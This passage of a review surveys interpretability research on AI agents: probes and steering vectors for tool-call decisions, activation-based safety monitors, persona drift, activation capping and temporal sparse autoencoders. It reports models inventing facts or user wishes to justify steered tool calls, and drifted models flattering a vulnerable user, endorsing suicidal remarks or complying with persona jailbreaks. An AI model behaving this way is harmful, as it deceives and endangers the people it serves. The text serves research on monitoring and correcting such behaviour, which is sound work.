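Aghzal and colleagues nevertheless expect the same difficulties in other agents. They cite studies in which coding agents misdiagnose a bug early and build their repairs on the mistake, and others in which agents choose the wrong tool and can't recover in later steps. These are better examples of failures that develop over a run than the CarMax search box, but we can't tell from the web study how well interpretability tools would work on them.

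The draft also responds to the objection that existing causal methods would be enough if researchers applied them more carefully. It accepts that these methods give partial insights, but argues that testing components one by one becomes unmanageable when many of them contribute to the same behavior. The web study doesn't settle this, because it didn't try some of the more careful options, including patching between the pairs that the deletion experiment produced.

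### What the researchers propose

Aghzal and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the cause of a failure is known. Such a benchmark would need to specify an environment, the kinds of runs an agent produces in it, the failure and its trigger. It would also need to define a correct explanation and measure whether a proposed one is accurate, complete and useful. No such benchmark exists for agents. Without one, the researchers in the web study had no record of which input the agent had relied on, so they could not independently check what their tools found.

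They also want methods that attribute a failure to many components and steps together, and ways to construct comparable runs in changing environments. Existing methods for constructing such runs assume that researchers know every state an environment can be in, which isn't true of the open web. For features, they propose training SAEs on agent runs, looking beyond single linear directions, and agreeing on a vocabulary for concepts such as goals and plans. They suggest tracking a model's beliefs from step to step to find when it stops considering alternatives and commits to a plan. They also suggest that researchers who find a planning circuit in a web agent check whether coding agents and robots have one too.

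Several of these proposals depend on the benchmark, because a method for finding the moment of commitment is hard to evaluate if nobody knows when the agent committed. Researchers could build in known causes by training an agent to rely on its history in some situations and on the current page in others, and then test whether their tools can tell the two apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues did something similar with small transformers that followed two different rules. A built-in fault might be easier to explain than one that arose during ordinary training, but a tool that failed even on the built-in fault would be a poor choice for the harder case.

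## Deciding whether to call a tool

Agents often act through tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search or a database query. Before the model writes a tool's name and arguments, it has to decide whether to call one.

Deciding whether to call a tool is probably the agent decision best suited to existing interpretability methods. It comes at a known point, before the model replies, so a researcher knows which activations to examine. The agent has only a few options, mainly to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or abstain because no available tool fits. Anyone can check the choice by reading the request and the list of tools. An agent with a tool that sets the volume should use it for "Set the volume to 70", but should ask what level the user wants after "Adjust the sound level". Without the tool, it should say that it can't help. When2Call, a benchmark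 from NVIDIA, contains thousands of such requests, each with its list of tools and the correct action.

### Reading the choice before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. They used requests from When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both datasets. Predictions got worse early in the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end.

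The probes predict what the model will do, not what it should do. Like the web agent's probe, they may rely on visible cues, such as the empty list of tools in some When2Call requests.

For steering, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before tool calls (μ₊) and before other replies (μ₋), and added the difference to the activation h:

h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋).

Adding the vector at the highest strengths α produced a tool call in 21% to 79% of the cases where the model had made none. Subtracting it prevented 11% to 58% of calls. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

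This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice, but weaker evidence that the model decides before it reasons, because the researchers also added the vector while the model was writing its reasoning. On When2Call, the vector turned 62% of Qwen's non-tool replies into tool calls when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it did not. If the model had already decided, reasoning should have made less difference. The vector seems to work partly by changing the reasoning that the model writes.

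When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume set, and set it to 100. Two language models compared the steered and unsteered replies. They gave the same classification to 58 of the new tool calls on When2Call, and in 53 of these, Qwen had invented facts, default values or wishes of the user to justify the call.

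### The Barclays toolkit

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) present a monitoring toolkit they developed at the bank Barclays. It reads an agent's activations before each step. One probe estimates whether the step needs a tool, and another estimates whether the tool action carries low, medium or high risk. They trained both probes on recorded multi-step runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset and applied them to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

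The software averages the activations over the last 32 tokens before the step, at six layers of GPT-OSS or four of Gemma. Existing SAEs convert the averages into features, and the first probe computes

p(tool needed) = σ(w·z + b),

where z contains the feature activations, w and b are learned, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The probe uses 200 features for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma.

On held-out steps, about half of which needed a tool, the probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes on the raw activations did better, but Tatsat and Shater prefer SAE features because a person can inspect them when auditing a warning. The strongest features for GPT-OSS have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which seem to describe the subject of a request more than a judgement that the model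 needs outside information.

The risk probe was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, but 88.8% of the test steps were low-risk, so labeling every step low-risk would have been almost as accurate. The probe did correctly identify 49 of the 69 high-risk steps.

Tatsat and Shater then set the strongest features to zero and ran the tool-need probe again on ten held-out steps per model. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed four of the ten predictions and changed the predicted probability by 0.43 on average. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed only one prediction. Removing random features had almost no effect.

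The experiment shows which features the probe relies on, but its evidence about how the model decides is correlational. Tatsat and Shater never ran GPT-OSS with the features removed, so it might have made the same tool calls without them. They acknowledge this limitation and leave interventions on the model to future work.

They also applied the probes to BFCL without retraining, which was a useful check because a change of format had weakened the web agent's probe. The tool-need probe agreed with the correct answer on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. However, the models' published error rates imply that about 88% of these steps needed a tool, so a probe that always answered "yes" would have roughly matched the GPT-OSS result and beaten the Gemma result.

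### Registering a need without acting on it

On the held-out Nemotron runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged 75.5% of these 343 missed calls. This suggests that the model's activations often encoded the need for a tool even when it didn't call one.

But the probe also detects 74% of all steps that need a tool, so its output hardly depends on whether the model makes the call. The model may represent the need equally well whether or not it makes the call, but act on it only sometimes. Or the probe may detect a property of the request, such as its numerical content, that the model never uses to determine that it needs a tool. Strengthening the relevant features on the missed steps and checking whether the model then makes the call would help to decide between these explanations.

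The probe would also raise many false alarms if used as a monitor. It wrongly flags 23% of the test steps that need no tool. At that rate, the held-out runs would produce roughly 200 false warnings alongside the 258 correct ones. A second language model that reads the same context could also serve as a monitor, and it would not need access to activations.

*REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites other work on the same gap. According to its review, Sun and colleagues detect the need for a tool before the model generates anything, and control whether it calls one by supplying the start of its reply. Cheng and colleagues measure a "knowing-doing gap" relative to each model's abilities, which matters because one model may need a calculator for a sum that another can do unaided. The Nemotron labels don't account for these differences between models.

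Information that is easy to read from a model's activations can be hard to use to control the model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines the activations at the last 12 or so reasoning tokens before an action. A readout predicted how decisively the model favoured one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline based on length. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random direction of the same size. Replacing the activations at all 12 tokens with those from another run redirected the action in 20.8% of cases. Editing the reasoning text had a much stronger effect than any of these changes. Decisiveness is a different property from the choice of action, so the readout and the interventions don't test quite the same thing.

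### From single requests to whole conversations

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same steering vectors work on both single requests and longer runs. They extracted the vectors once, from 8,100 pairs of responses based on When2Call's training data. Both responses in a pair answer the same request with the same tools available, but only one takes the target action (call, clarify or abstain). The simplest extraction method averages the difference between the two responses' activations across pairs. Others use the main direction of variation in the activations (PCA) or in the paired differences (LAT), a probe's weights, an SAE feature, or shifts in selected attention heads.

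The single-turn cases come from When2Call's separate test set. Filtering left 3,109 cases (1,226 for call, 873 for clarify and 1,010 for abstain), and Cai and colleagues scored 200 of each type. In the clarify and abstain cases, a second turn supplies the missing information or tool. The follow-up counts as a success only if the model responded correctly the first time and then makes a valid call.

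The multi-turn test has 600 BFCL conversations. Software executes each tool call, so a call that copies a file, for example, changes what the agent can do next. A conversation succeeds only if every execution check passes and the agent responds properly when information or a tool is missing. The same vector stays active throughout.

The table shows success rates in percent. The last column gives the range across steering methods.

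| Model | Test | No steering | Prompt instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | First decision | 32.0 | 40.5 | 32.8–42.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Follow-up | 13.0 | 24.5 | 14.3–18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Multi-turn | 8.3 | 9.5 | 8.2–10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First decision | 25.7 | 41.0 | 25.5–29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Follow-up | 2.0 | 20.8 | 1.8–4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-turn | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.3–7.0 |
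| Gemma 2 9B | First decision | 38.7 | 65.7 | 39.5–46.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Follow-up | 20.5 | 45.3 | 21.3–26.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Multi-turn | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.2 |

Even the single-turn gains are modest, although the vector pushes the model towards the correct action in each case, which an agent in use would not know. A written instruction worked about as well as the best vector on Qwen's first decisions and much better on those of the other two models.

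These results look much weaker than the flips that Esakkiraja and colleagues report, partly because the two studies define success differently. Esakkiraja and colleagues count setting the volume to 100 to play a song as a successful flip, but Cai and colleagues would count it as a failure because they require an appropriate response with valid arguments. Cai and colleagues also took their vectors from the end of finished responses, so the vectors may capture what a tool call looks like better than what leads to one.

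In the multi-turn test, the best method completed 63 of 600 conversations on Qwen, compared with 50 without steering and 57 with the written instruction. On Llama the figures were 42, 18 and 28, and on Gemma 7, 3 and 6. Only the gain on Llama is convincingly large. If Cai and colleagues chose the best layer and strength on the test conversations, as they did on their instruction-following test, even that gain is somewhat overstated.

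Most methods that help with single requests also help a little in conversations, but the size of the gain on single requests poorly predicts the gain in conversations. PCA was the best method for Qwen's first decisions but only equalled the written instruction in the multi-turn test. On Llama, the probe's vector produced one more correct first decision in 600 than no steering, yet it was the best method in conversations. The vector may have improved something other than the decision that Cai and colleagues extracted it for.

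The fixed vector probably causes some of the failures. Once the user has answered a question, the agent should call the tool, but a "clarify" vector still pushes it to ask. This would explain why PCA beat the written instruction on Qwen's first decisions but reached only 16.3% in the follow-up, against 24.5% for the instruction. The scoring also lowers the results, since one wrong argument anywhere in a conversation makes the whole conversation fail, so the combined score doesn't show how often the choice to call a tool was the problem.

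### Starting from whole runs

Du and colleagues start from the outcomes of whole runs and look for the steps that might explain them. They have GPT-5.6-sol, a strong model from OpenAI, attempt each task four times, and keep the tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They then run the transcripts of those attempts through a smaller open model and record its activations. The goal is to improve the smaller model without training it.

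A successful run can contain bad steps and a failed run good ones, so comparing all their activations would mix the two. The method therefore pairs a step from a successful run with a similar one from a failed run of the same task. In both, the latest tool result must have changed the activations by a similar amount, and the words of the coming response must be about equally easy to read from them. The method prefers pairs with the same kind of tool and a similar amount of preceding text. It ranks the pairs by

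G = ½(|ΔC_start| + |ΔC_end|) + |ΔS|

and keeps the top half. C measures how much of the change caused by the tool result remains at the start and end of the response, S measures how similar that change is to the next one, and Δ is the difference between the two steps.

For each selected step, the software computes

r = ½(h_start + h_end) − h_before,

where h_before is the activation at the last token before the response, and h_start and h_end are those at its first and last words. The steering direction is the average of r in the successful runs minus its average in the failed ones. Du and colleagues add it once before every response. It can therefore influence whether the agent calls a tool, but they don't test that decision separately.

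The evaluation used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Like the method, "outcomes only" uses successful and failed runs, but it doesn't select steps. "Prompt" adds written advice about using feedback. The table shows tasks solved.

| Model | Unmodified | Prompt | Outcomes only | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30 | 31 | 32 | 35 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 18 | 13 | 22 | 23 |
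| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

REVEAL raised accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points over the unmodified models on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with tools available. Selecting steps accounts for only part of these gains. Compared with using outcomes alone, it added one to three tasks on Terminal-Bench, which chance could explain, and 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on the exam. All six differences are positive, so some benefit is likely.

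A more serious problem is that Du and colleagues built the direction from runs on the same collection of tasks they used for evaluation. For Terminal-Bench, they used 124 runs on 33 tasks. The direction may therefore contain hints about particular tasks, and its effect on new tasks is unknown. But Qwen fine-tuned on the same 124 runs had the same advantage and solved only 32 tasks. REVEAL also reduced Qwen's tool calls from about 48 to 28 per task.

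*TACT* (Sui, Chen et al., 2026) labels individual steps instead of whole runs. It defines a coding agent as overthinking when it keeps reasoning about information it already has, and as overacting when it calls tools without using recent results. Two directions in the agent's activations separate these steps from well-balanced ones with an AUC of about 0.9. During a run, the method measures each step's activation along both directions and moves it back if it has drifted too far. Unlike the fixed vectors in RealControlBench, this correction depends on the agent's current state.

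The share of tasks solved, averaged over three benchmarks, rose by 5.8 percentage points on Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and the agents needed up to 26% fewer steps. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) reports gains of 2% to 7% when applying TACT to coding tasks. These results are better than the multi-turn results in RealControlBench, but the tasks and models differ too much to attribute the difference to the adaptive correction alone.

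### What a successful steering experiment shows

If adding a vector makes a model call more tools, the decision depends on something the vector changes. The vector might represent the decision itself. It might also make the model treat an incomplete request as complete, or accept an unsuitable tool, as in the "Baby Shark" example. Or it might make the model more inclined to act in general. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) gives some reason to consider this last possibility. Yap derived steering vectors for five agent traits and concluded that they reflect a single axis of agency.

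A probe's accuracy on an attention head also doesn't show that steering the head will change the model's behavior. In another part of RealControlBench, Cai and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-8B end its answers with "Hope this helps!". Probes on 650 of its 1,152 attention heads perfectly distinguished prompts that asked for this ending from prompts that didn't, but steering 48 of the best-scoring heads never produced it. The probes may have succeeded simply because the prompts contained different words.

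To explain how a model decides to call a tool, researchers would have to find the components that produce the direction and trace how later layers use it. Esakkiraja, Cai, Du and their colleagues didn't attempt this in their steering experiments, but the tool decision is unusually well suited to it. A researcher could give the model the request "Set the volume to 70" twice, once with the volume tool and once with an unrelated tool of the same length. Patching activations between the two prompts could then identify the components that respond to the missing tool. Repeating the experiment with several earlier turns in the prompt would test whether the same components respond to it later in a conversation.

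## Persona drift over many turns

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call a change in the character a model presents "persona drift". Unlike an agent's decision to call a tool, this change may not come at a known point, so they track it with one number per reply, computed from the model's activations. In one conversation, a simulated user gradually came to believe that they were developing a theory of AI consciousness with Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. At first Qwen hedged and said it was not aware in the way the user was. Later, after the user mentioned that relatives were worried about them, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

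### Finding the direction

The method builds on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that represent character traits. As Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found seven of them in two small models, including vectors for evil, sycophancy and humour. To find each one, they compared a model's activations when it was prompted to show the trait and when it was prompted to suppress it. Adding the "evil" vector brought out harmful behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour.

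Lu and colleagues started from whole characters instead. They had a language model draw up 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and write five system prompts for each (a system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation). Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B then answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Each model also produced 1,200 replies as itself. A judge model picked out the replies that really adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens of those replies. The Assistant Axis is the difference

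v = ā_default − (1/R) Σᵣ āᵣ,

where ā_default is the average activation when the model answers as itself, āᵣ is the average when it fully plays role *r*, and R is the number of roles. The questions are the same on both sides, so differences in subject matter should largely cancel out. Differences in style do not, so the axis may partly reflect how plainly or theatrically the model writes.

A second analysis gave a similar direction, the one along which the role averages differ most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters at one end to reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The default replies lay very close to the consultants' end.

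Steering showed that the axis also influences behaviour. When Qwen had to act as a debugger and someone asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering the models towards the Assistant end made them less likely to comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

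### Measuring a conversation

To place a reply on the axis, Lu and colleagues average its activations and project the result:

p = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ · v/‖v‖,

where hᵢ is the activation at token *i* of a reply with *n* tokens. A high *p* means that the activations resemble those of the default Assistant. This takes very little computation, since the model calculates the activations anyway.

The conversations covered four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, the researchers wrote five user profiles and had a language model invent 20 topics per profile. Another model then played the user for up to 15 turns. For Qwen 3 32B with GPT-5 as the user, this gave 100 conversations per domain, and the researchers averaged the replies at each turn across conversations. They repeated the experiment with two other models as the user.

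Qwen drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the Assistant's normal range, but moved much further from the Assistant end in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The other two models showed the same broad pattern, though Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but the simulated user may also drift. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) applied a similar projection to a model playing the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The model's activations moved away from the user role as the conversations went on. If GPT-5 drifts similarly when it plays the user, some of the measured drift could be a response to an increasingly unusual user.

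### Drift and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether distance from the Assistant matters for safety. In the first turn, the model had a role prompt and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests. Combining 275 roles with ten harmless questions gave 2,750 different first turns.

The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models close to the Assistant end very rarely complied. Further away, compliance depended a lot on the role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful replies.

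A low projection is therefore a weak warning sign on its own. The test also used explicit role prompts that stayed in effect during the second turn, so it doesn't show how often a model that has drifted without such a prompt will help with a harmful request.

### The latest message or the whole history

A falling curve could mean that the model drifts gradually, or that it responds afresh to each message while the messages become more extreme. To test this, Lu and colleagues used a separate model to turn each of 15,000 user messages into a vector representing its meaning. A regression on these vectors alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that a reply's position depends most on the latest message.

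The two figures fit that conclusion better than a simple form of accumulation, in which every message would push the model a certain distance from wherever it was and so should predict the change well. If position depends only on the latest message, that message should predict the position well but may predict the change poorly, because the change also depends on the previous message. Under simple assumptions, a correlation of 0.8 between successive positions would give exactly the 10% that the researchers found.

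But the latest message reflects much of the conversation's history. It shows whether the conversation is about coding or grief, and the topic alone predicts part of the position. It also responds to the model's earlier replies. A better test would put the same message after different histories and compare the positions of the replies, but Lu and colleagues did not run one.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged and edited only the stored keys and values at the model's earlier replies, moving them by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. Because only the stored keys and values differed, earlier replies evidently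 influence the persona through the attention heads. The experiment covered only one conversation and one question.

In a second experiment, the model was held near the Assistant end only while it was writing. Its activations on the user's messages hardly changed. This suggests that the model does not maintain its persona continuously, and may instead recover it from its earlier replies each time it answers.

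These results suggest that the current message largely determines where a reply falls, but that what the model computed during earlier replies can still affect it. Much of the gradual drift probably comes from the conversation itself, as each side pushes it a little further.

A behavioural study gives more evidence against slow accumulation. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding-agent sessions. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and threw the copy away. A judge model scored how closely the answer resembled a normal assistant's, from 0 to 3. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length.

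On one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower with the real session than with the filler. The difference was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily, but each prompt held only about 30,000 characters, so later prompts may not have contained more text than early ones. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the specific history seems to matter little.

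Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding, but this may not contradict Ding and colleagues' result. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues asked about something else after the coding. A model may stay in character while it works and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

### Limiting activations along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift, with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, it replaces each activation *h* with

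h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where *v* now has a length of one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the projection is 7, the formula adds 3*v* and brings the projection up to 10. If the projection is already 12, nothing changes.

They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections in the replies they had used to map the roles and traits. Capping worked best on eight of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle or later part of the network. Harmful replies to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, stayed about the same.

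The 60% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold using results on these same tests. Each jailbreak consists of one role prompt and one question, so the tests don't measure drift over many turns.

For longer conversations, the evidence comes from a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping switched on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user who believed in a new kind of mind, and Llama recognised suicidal remarks that it had endorsed without capping. These are striking improvements in serious cases, but there are too few cases to show how often capping helps. We also don't know how capping affects long, legitimate work, such as writing a novel in a character's voice.

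### When a direction changes its meaning

All these measurements assume that the axis means the same thing throughout a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The paper studies a direction for factuality, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and trained a probe on the activations at the answer token to tell true answers from false ones. For a set of questions, they then computed

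margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the true answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the false one. If a true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores change places, it subtracts 3.

A short prompt reversed the first version of the probe. After the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, false answers scored higher than true ones. The probe might have been measuring which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data.

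They then fed the model existing conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one it talks about its own consciousness, and in another it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions, but it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, even with the improved probe. The model's accuracy in answering the chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, while on general facts it was still 95%.

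The direction could also reverse as soon as the role changed. When the model played both sides in an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story clearly labelled as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and that its underlying knowledge has not changed. This fits the finding that the latest message largely determines a reply's position on the Assistant Axis.

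Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. The researchers fitted another direction just before the answer, and steering along it made the model more likely to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made the model more likely to say "no". It still worked roughly as intended after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works in one long context may not work in another.

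### A shift in the model or in the measure

If a reply's projection on the Assistant Axis is lower at turn 20 than at turn 1, the activations have changed, but the persona may not have. Lu and colleagues fitted the axis on replies to single questions, and by turn 20 it may no longer separate the Assistant from other characters in the same way. The drop could therefore come from a shift in the persona, a change in what the axis measures, or both. Probes trained on short texts can fail on long ones for similar reasons.

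Neither group checked the axis by fitting it again late in a conversation. A researcher could do this by adding the role prompts and the default prompts to the end of a 20-turn conversation and computing a second axis from the replies. If the second axis points in nearly the same direction as the first, the original measure is probably still sound.

Another check is to ask the same question after every turn, on a copy of the conversation, and compare the answers' projections. This removes differences that arise only because replies about grief and replies about code use different words. Lampinen and colleagues asked the same questions at different points, but they were studying factuality. Lu and colleagues projected whatever the model wrote next.

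It would also help to know whether a given projection is associated with the same behaviour early and late in a conversation. Lu and colleagues related projections to harmful replies only in two-turn conversations, so their results don't answer this question.

The most informative check of whether a direction keeps its meaning may be to make the same intervention early and late in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did this with their direction and got opposite effects within one conversation. The case studies with capping partially test the Assistant Axis, because the late replies became more like the Assistant's. But capping was on from the start, so the late replies may have differed because the conversation had taken a different course. Beckmann and Butlin made their edit after the persona had shifted, and it worked in the expected direction, so the axis seems to have kept at least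 its rough meaning in that conversation. We still can't assume that a fall of two units means as much at turn 20 as at turn 1.

### Where long exchanges settle

If replies depend so much on the latest message, the course of a conversation should depend on both participants. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, in which a model debated either a copy of itself or another model. They represented the meaning of each response as a vector of 384 numbers. The study is behavioural because it did not use the models' activations.

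When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations began in similar places but ended in regions typical of each model, which Ko and Geiping call attractor-like. Claude Haiku, for example, often ended by commenting on the conversation itself. The pattern also appeared when the models weren't assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions. Ko and Geiping also cite an Anthropic report that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols.

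One of their main statistics is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat any value above one as a sign of separation. But this ratio equals

1 + W_B/W_A + D²/W_A,

where W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two models' endpoints and D is the distance between their centres. It is above one by definition, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs and the differences in style are better evidence.

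When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Pairs ranged from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which ended 68% closer, to Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Influence was also unequal. Models paired with Claude Haiku began to comment more on the conversation, while Haiku moved relatively little.

An endpoint here is the last turn, so the study doesn't show that a debate would stay there if it continued. A stronger test of an attractor would be to disturb the conversation and see whether it returns. One case study by Lu and colleagues hints at such a return. They told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, which moved it far from the Assistant end. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen returned to the Assistant range and refused the next harmful request about half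 the time.

### What the projection leaves unexplained

Projecting activations onto the axis measures a shift but does not identify the circuit that produces it. Capping activations along the axis shows that they affect the replies, but not which attention heads and feed-forward layers shifted them, or which parts of the conversation those components used. Lampinen and colleagues likewise do not explain how the factuality direction reverses.

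A first experiment could build on the edit to the stored keys and values. A researcher could ask "who are you?" after two conversations of equal length, one ordinary and one drifted, and copy the stored vectors from the ordinary conversation into the drifted one, one earlier reply at a time. If a few replies account for most of the effect, the next step would be to find the heads that read from them. If every reply contributes a little, features that stay active over many tokens may be a better unit to trace. Copying between conversations with different text is subject to the stationarity problem, so it would be safer to begin with two versions of the same conversation that differ in a single reply.

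## Features that last longer than one token

An agent's goal or persona can last for thousands of tokens, but a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each token's activation separately. Something the model represents for a whole page may therefore appear as hundreds of brief activations of many different features. Since late 2025, several groups have redesigned the SAE to find features that stay active across many tokens.

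### What the standard objective leaves out

A standard SAE turns the activation xₜ at token *t* into a list of feature activations fₜ, and then tries to rebuild xₜ from the list:

fₜ = σ(W_enc xₜ + b_enc),

x̂ₜ = W_dec fₜ + b_dec.

The matrices W and the vectors b are learned, and σ sets most of the feature activations to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

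(1/T) Σₜ [‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + β R(fₜ)],

where R grows with the number or strength of active features and β sets how much this matters. Many recent SAEs use a fixed budget in place of the penalty. A common version, BatchTopK, keeps only the largest activations in each batch of tokens, for example 20 per token on average.

Each term in the sum depends on a single token, so shuffling the training tokens would not change the total. Researchers often do shuffle them. Ameisen and colleagues shuffled individual tokens when training their transcoders, and found that results were significantly worse without shuffling. This is probably because neighbouring activations are similar, so a batch of consecutive tokens has little variety. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that a partial shuffle would work just as well.

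A standard SAE can still find a feature for a topic, because attention heads have already brought information about earlier text into each activation. But the training objective does little to keep such a feature active from one token to the next. Suppose that, on a page about Texas, a "Texas" feature would remove 1% of the reconstruction error at every token, while a feature for a particular word would remove 10% at the few tokens where the word occurs. If the SAE can use only 20 features per token, "Texas" is active only where it is among the 20 most useful. If it is missing at every third token, the error rises slightly, but the objective adds no penalty for the gaps themselves. The SAE could also replace "Texas" with several narrower features, such as "the word *state* in a text about Texas", without using more features per token.

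### Assumptions about time

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make this point formally. Minimising the SAE's loss is equivalent to finding the most probable features for the observed activations, given a prior assumption about which features are likely. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, that assumption has the form

P(f₁, …, f_T) = P(f₁) × P(f₂) × … × P(f_T).

It treats the features at each token as independent of those at every other token. It also implies that the fifth token of a text needs about as many features as the five-hundredth.

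Measurements on two language models contradict both parts. The activations varied in more independent directions later in the text, and the previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. By chance alone, 500 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions (the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations) would account for about 22% of the variance of another random vector. But the real activations had much more structure over time than an artificial signal with constant statistics.

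Lubana and colleagues also prove that a small budget can force an SAE to use different sets of features for nearly identical activations, even when reconstruction is good. This happens when the activations around some point vary in at least as many independent ways as the number of features the budget allows. A state that changes smoothly in the model can then look like features switching on and off.

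An alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. A learned attention module predicts one part from earlier activations, and a sparse set of features describes the remainder, which is new at the current token. Only the new part has to be independent over time. In the paper's tests, the predictable part followed the events of a story and changed smoothly over exchanges between a user and an assistant.

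Part of a model's activations can be predictable without being carried forward from earlier text. A page about cosmology keeps mentioning cosmology, so its activations would resemble one another even if the model inferred the topic again at every sentence.

### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard encoder and decoder but changes the loss. The paper assumes that some of what a model represents, such as the subject of a text, stays roughly constant from token to token, while other things, such as parts of speech, change quickly. It therefore reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and leaves the rest for low-level ones.

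The reconstruction loss has two terms:

L_rec = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖².

Here x̂_high uses only the high-level features and x̂_all uses the whole dictionary. The high-level features have to explain as much as they can by themselves, and the low-level ones fill in the rest.

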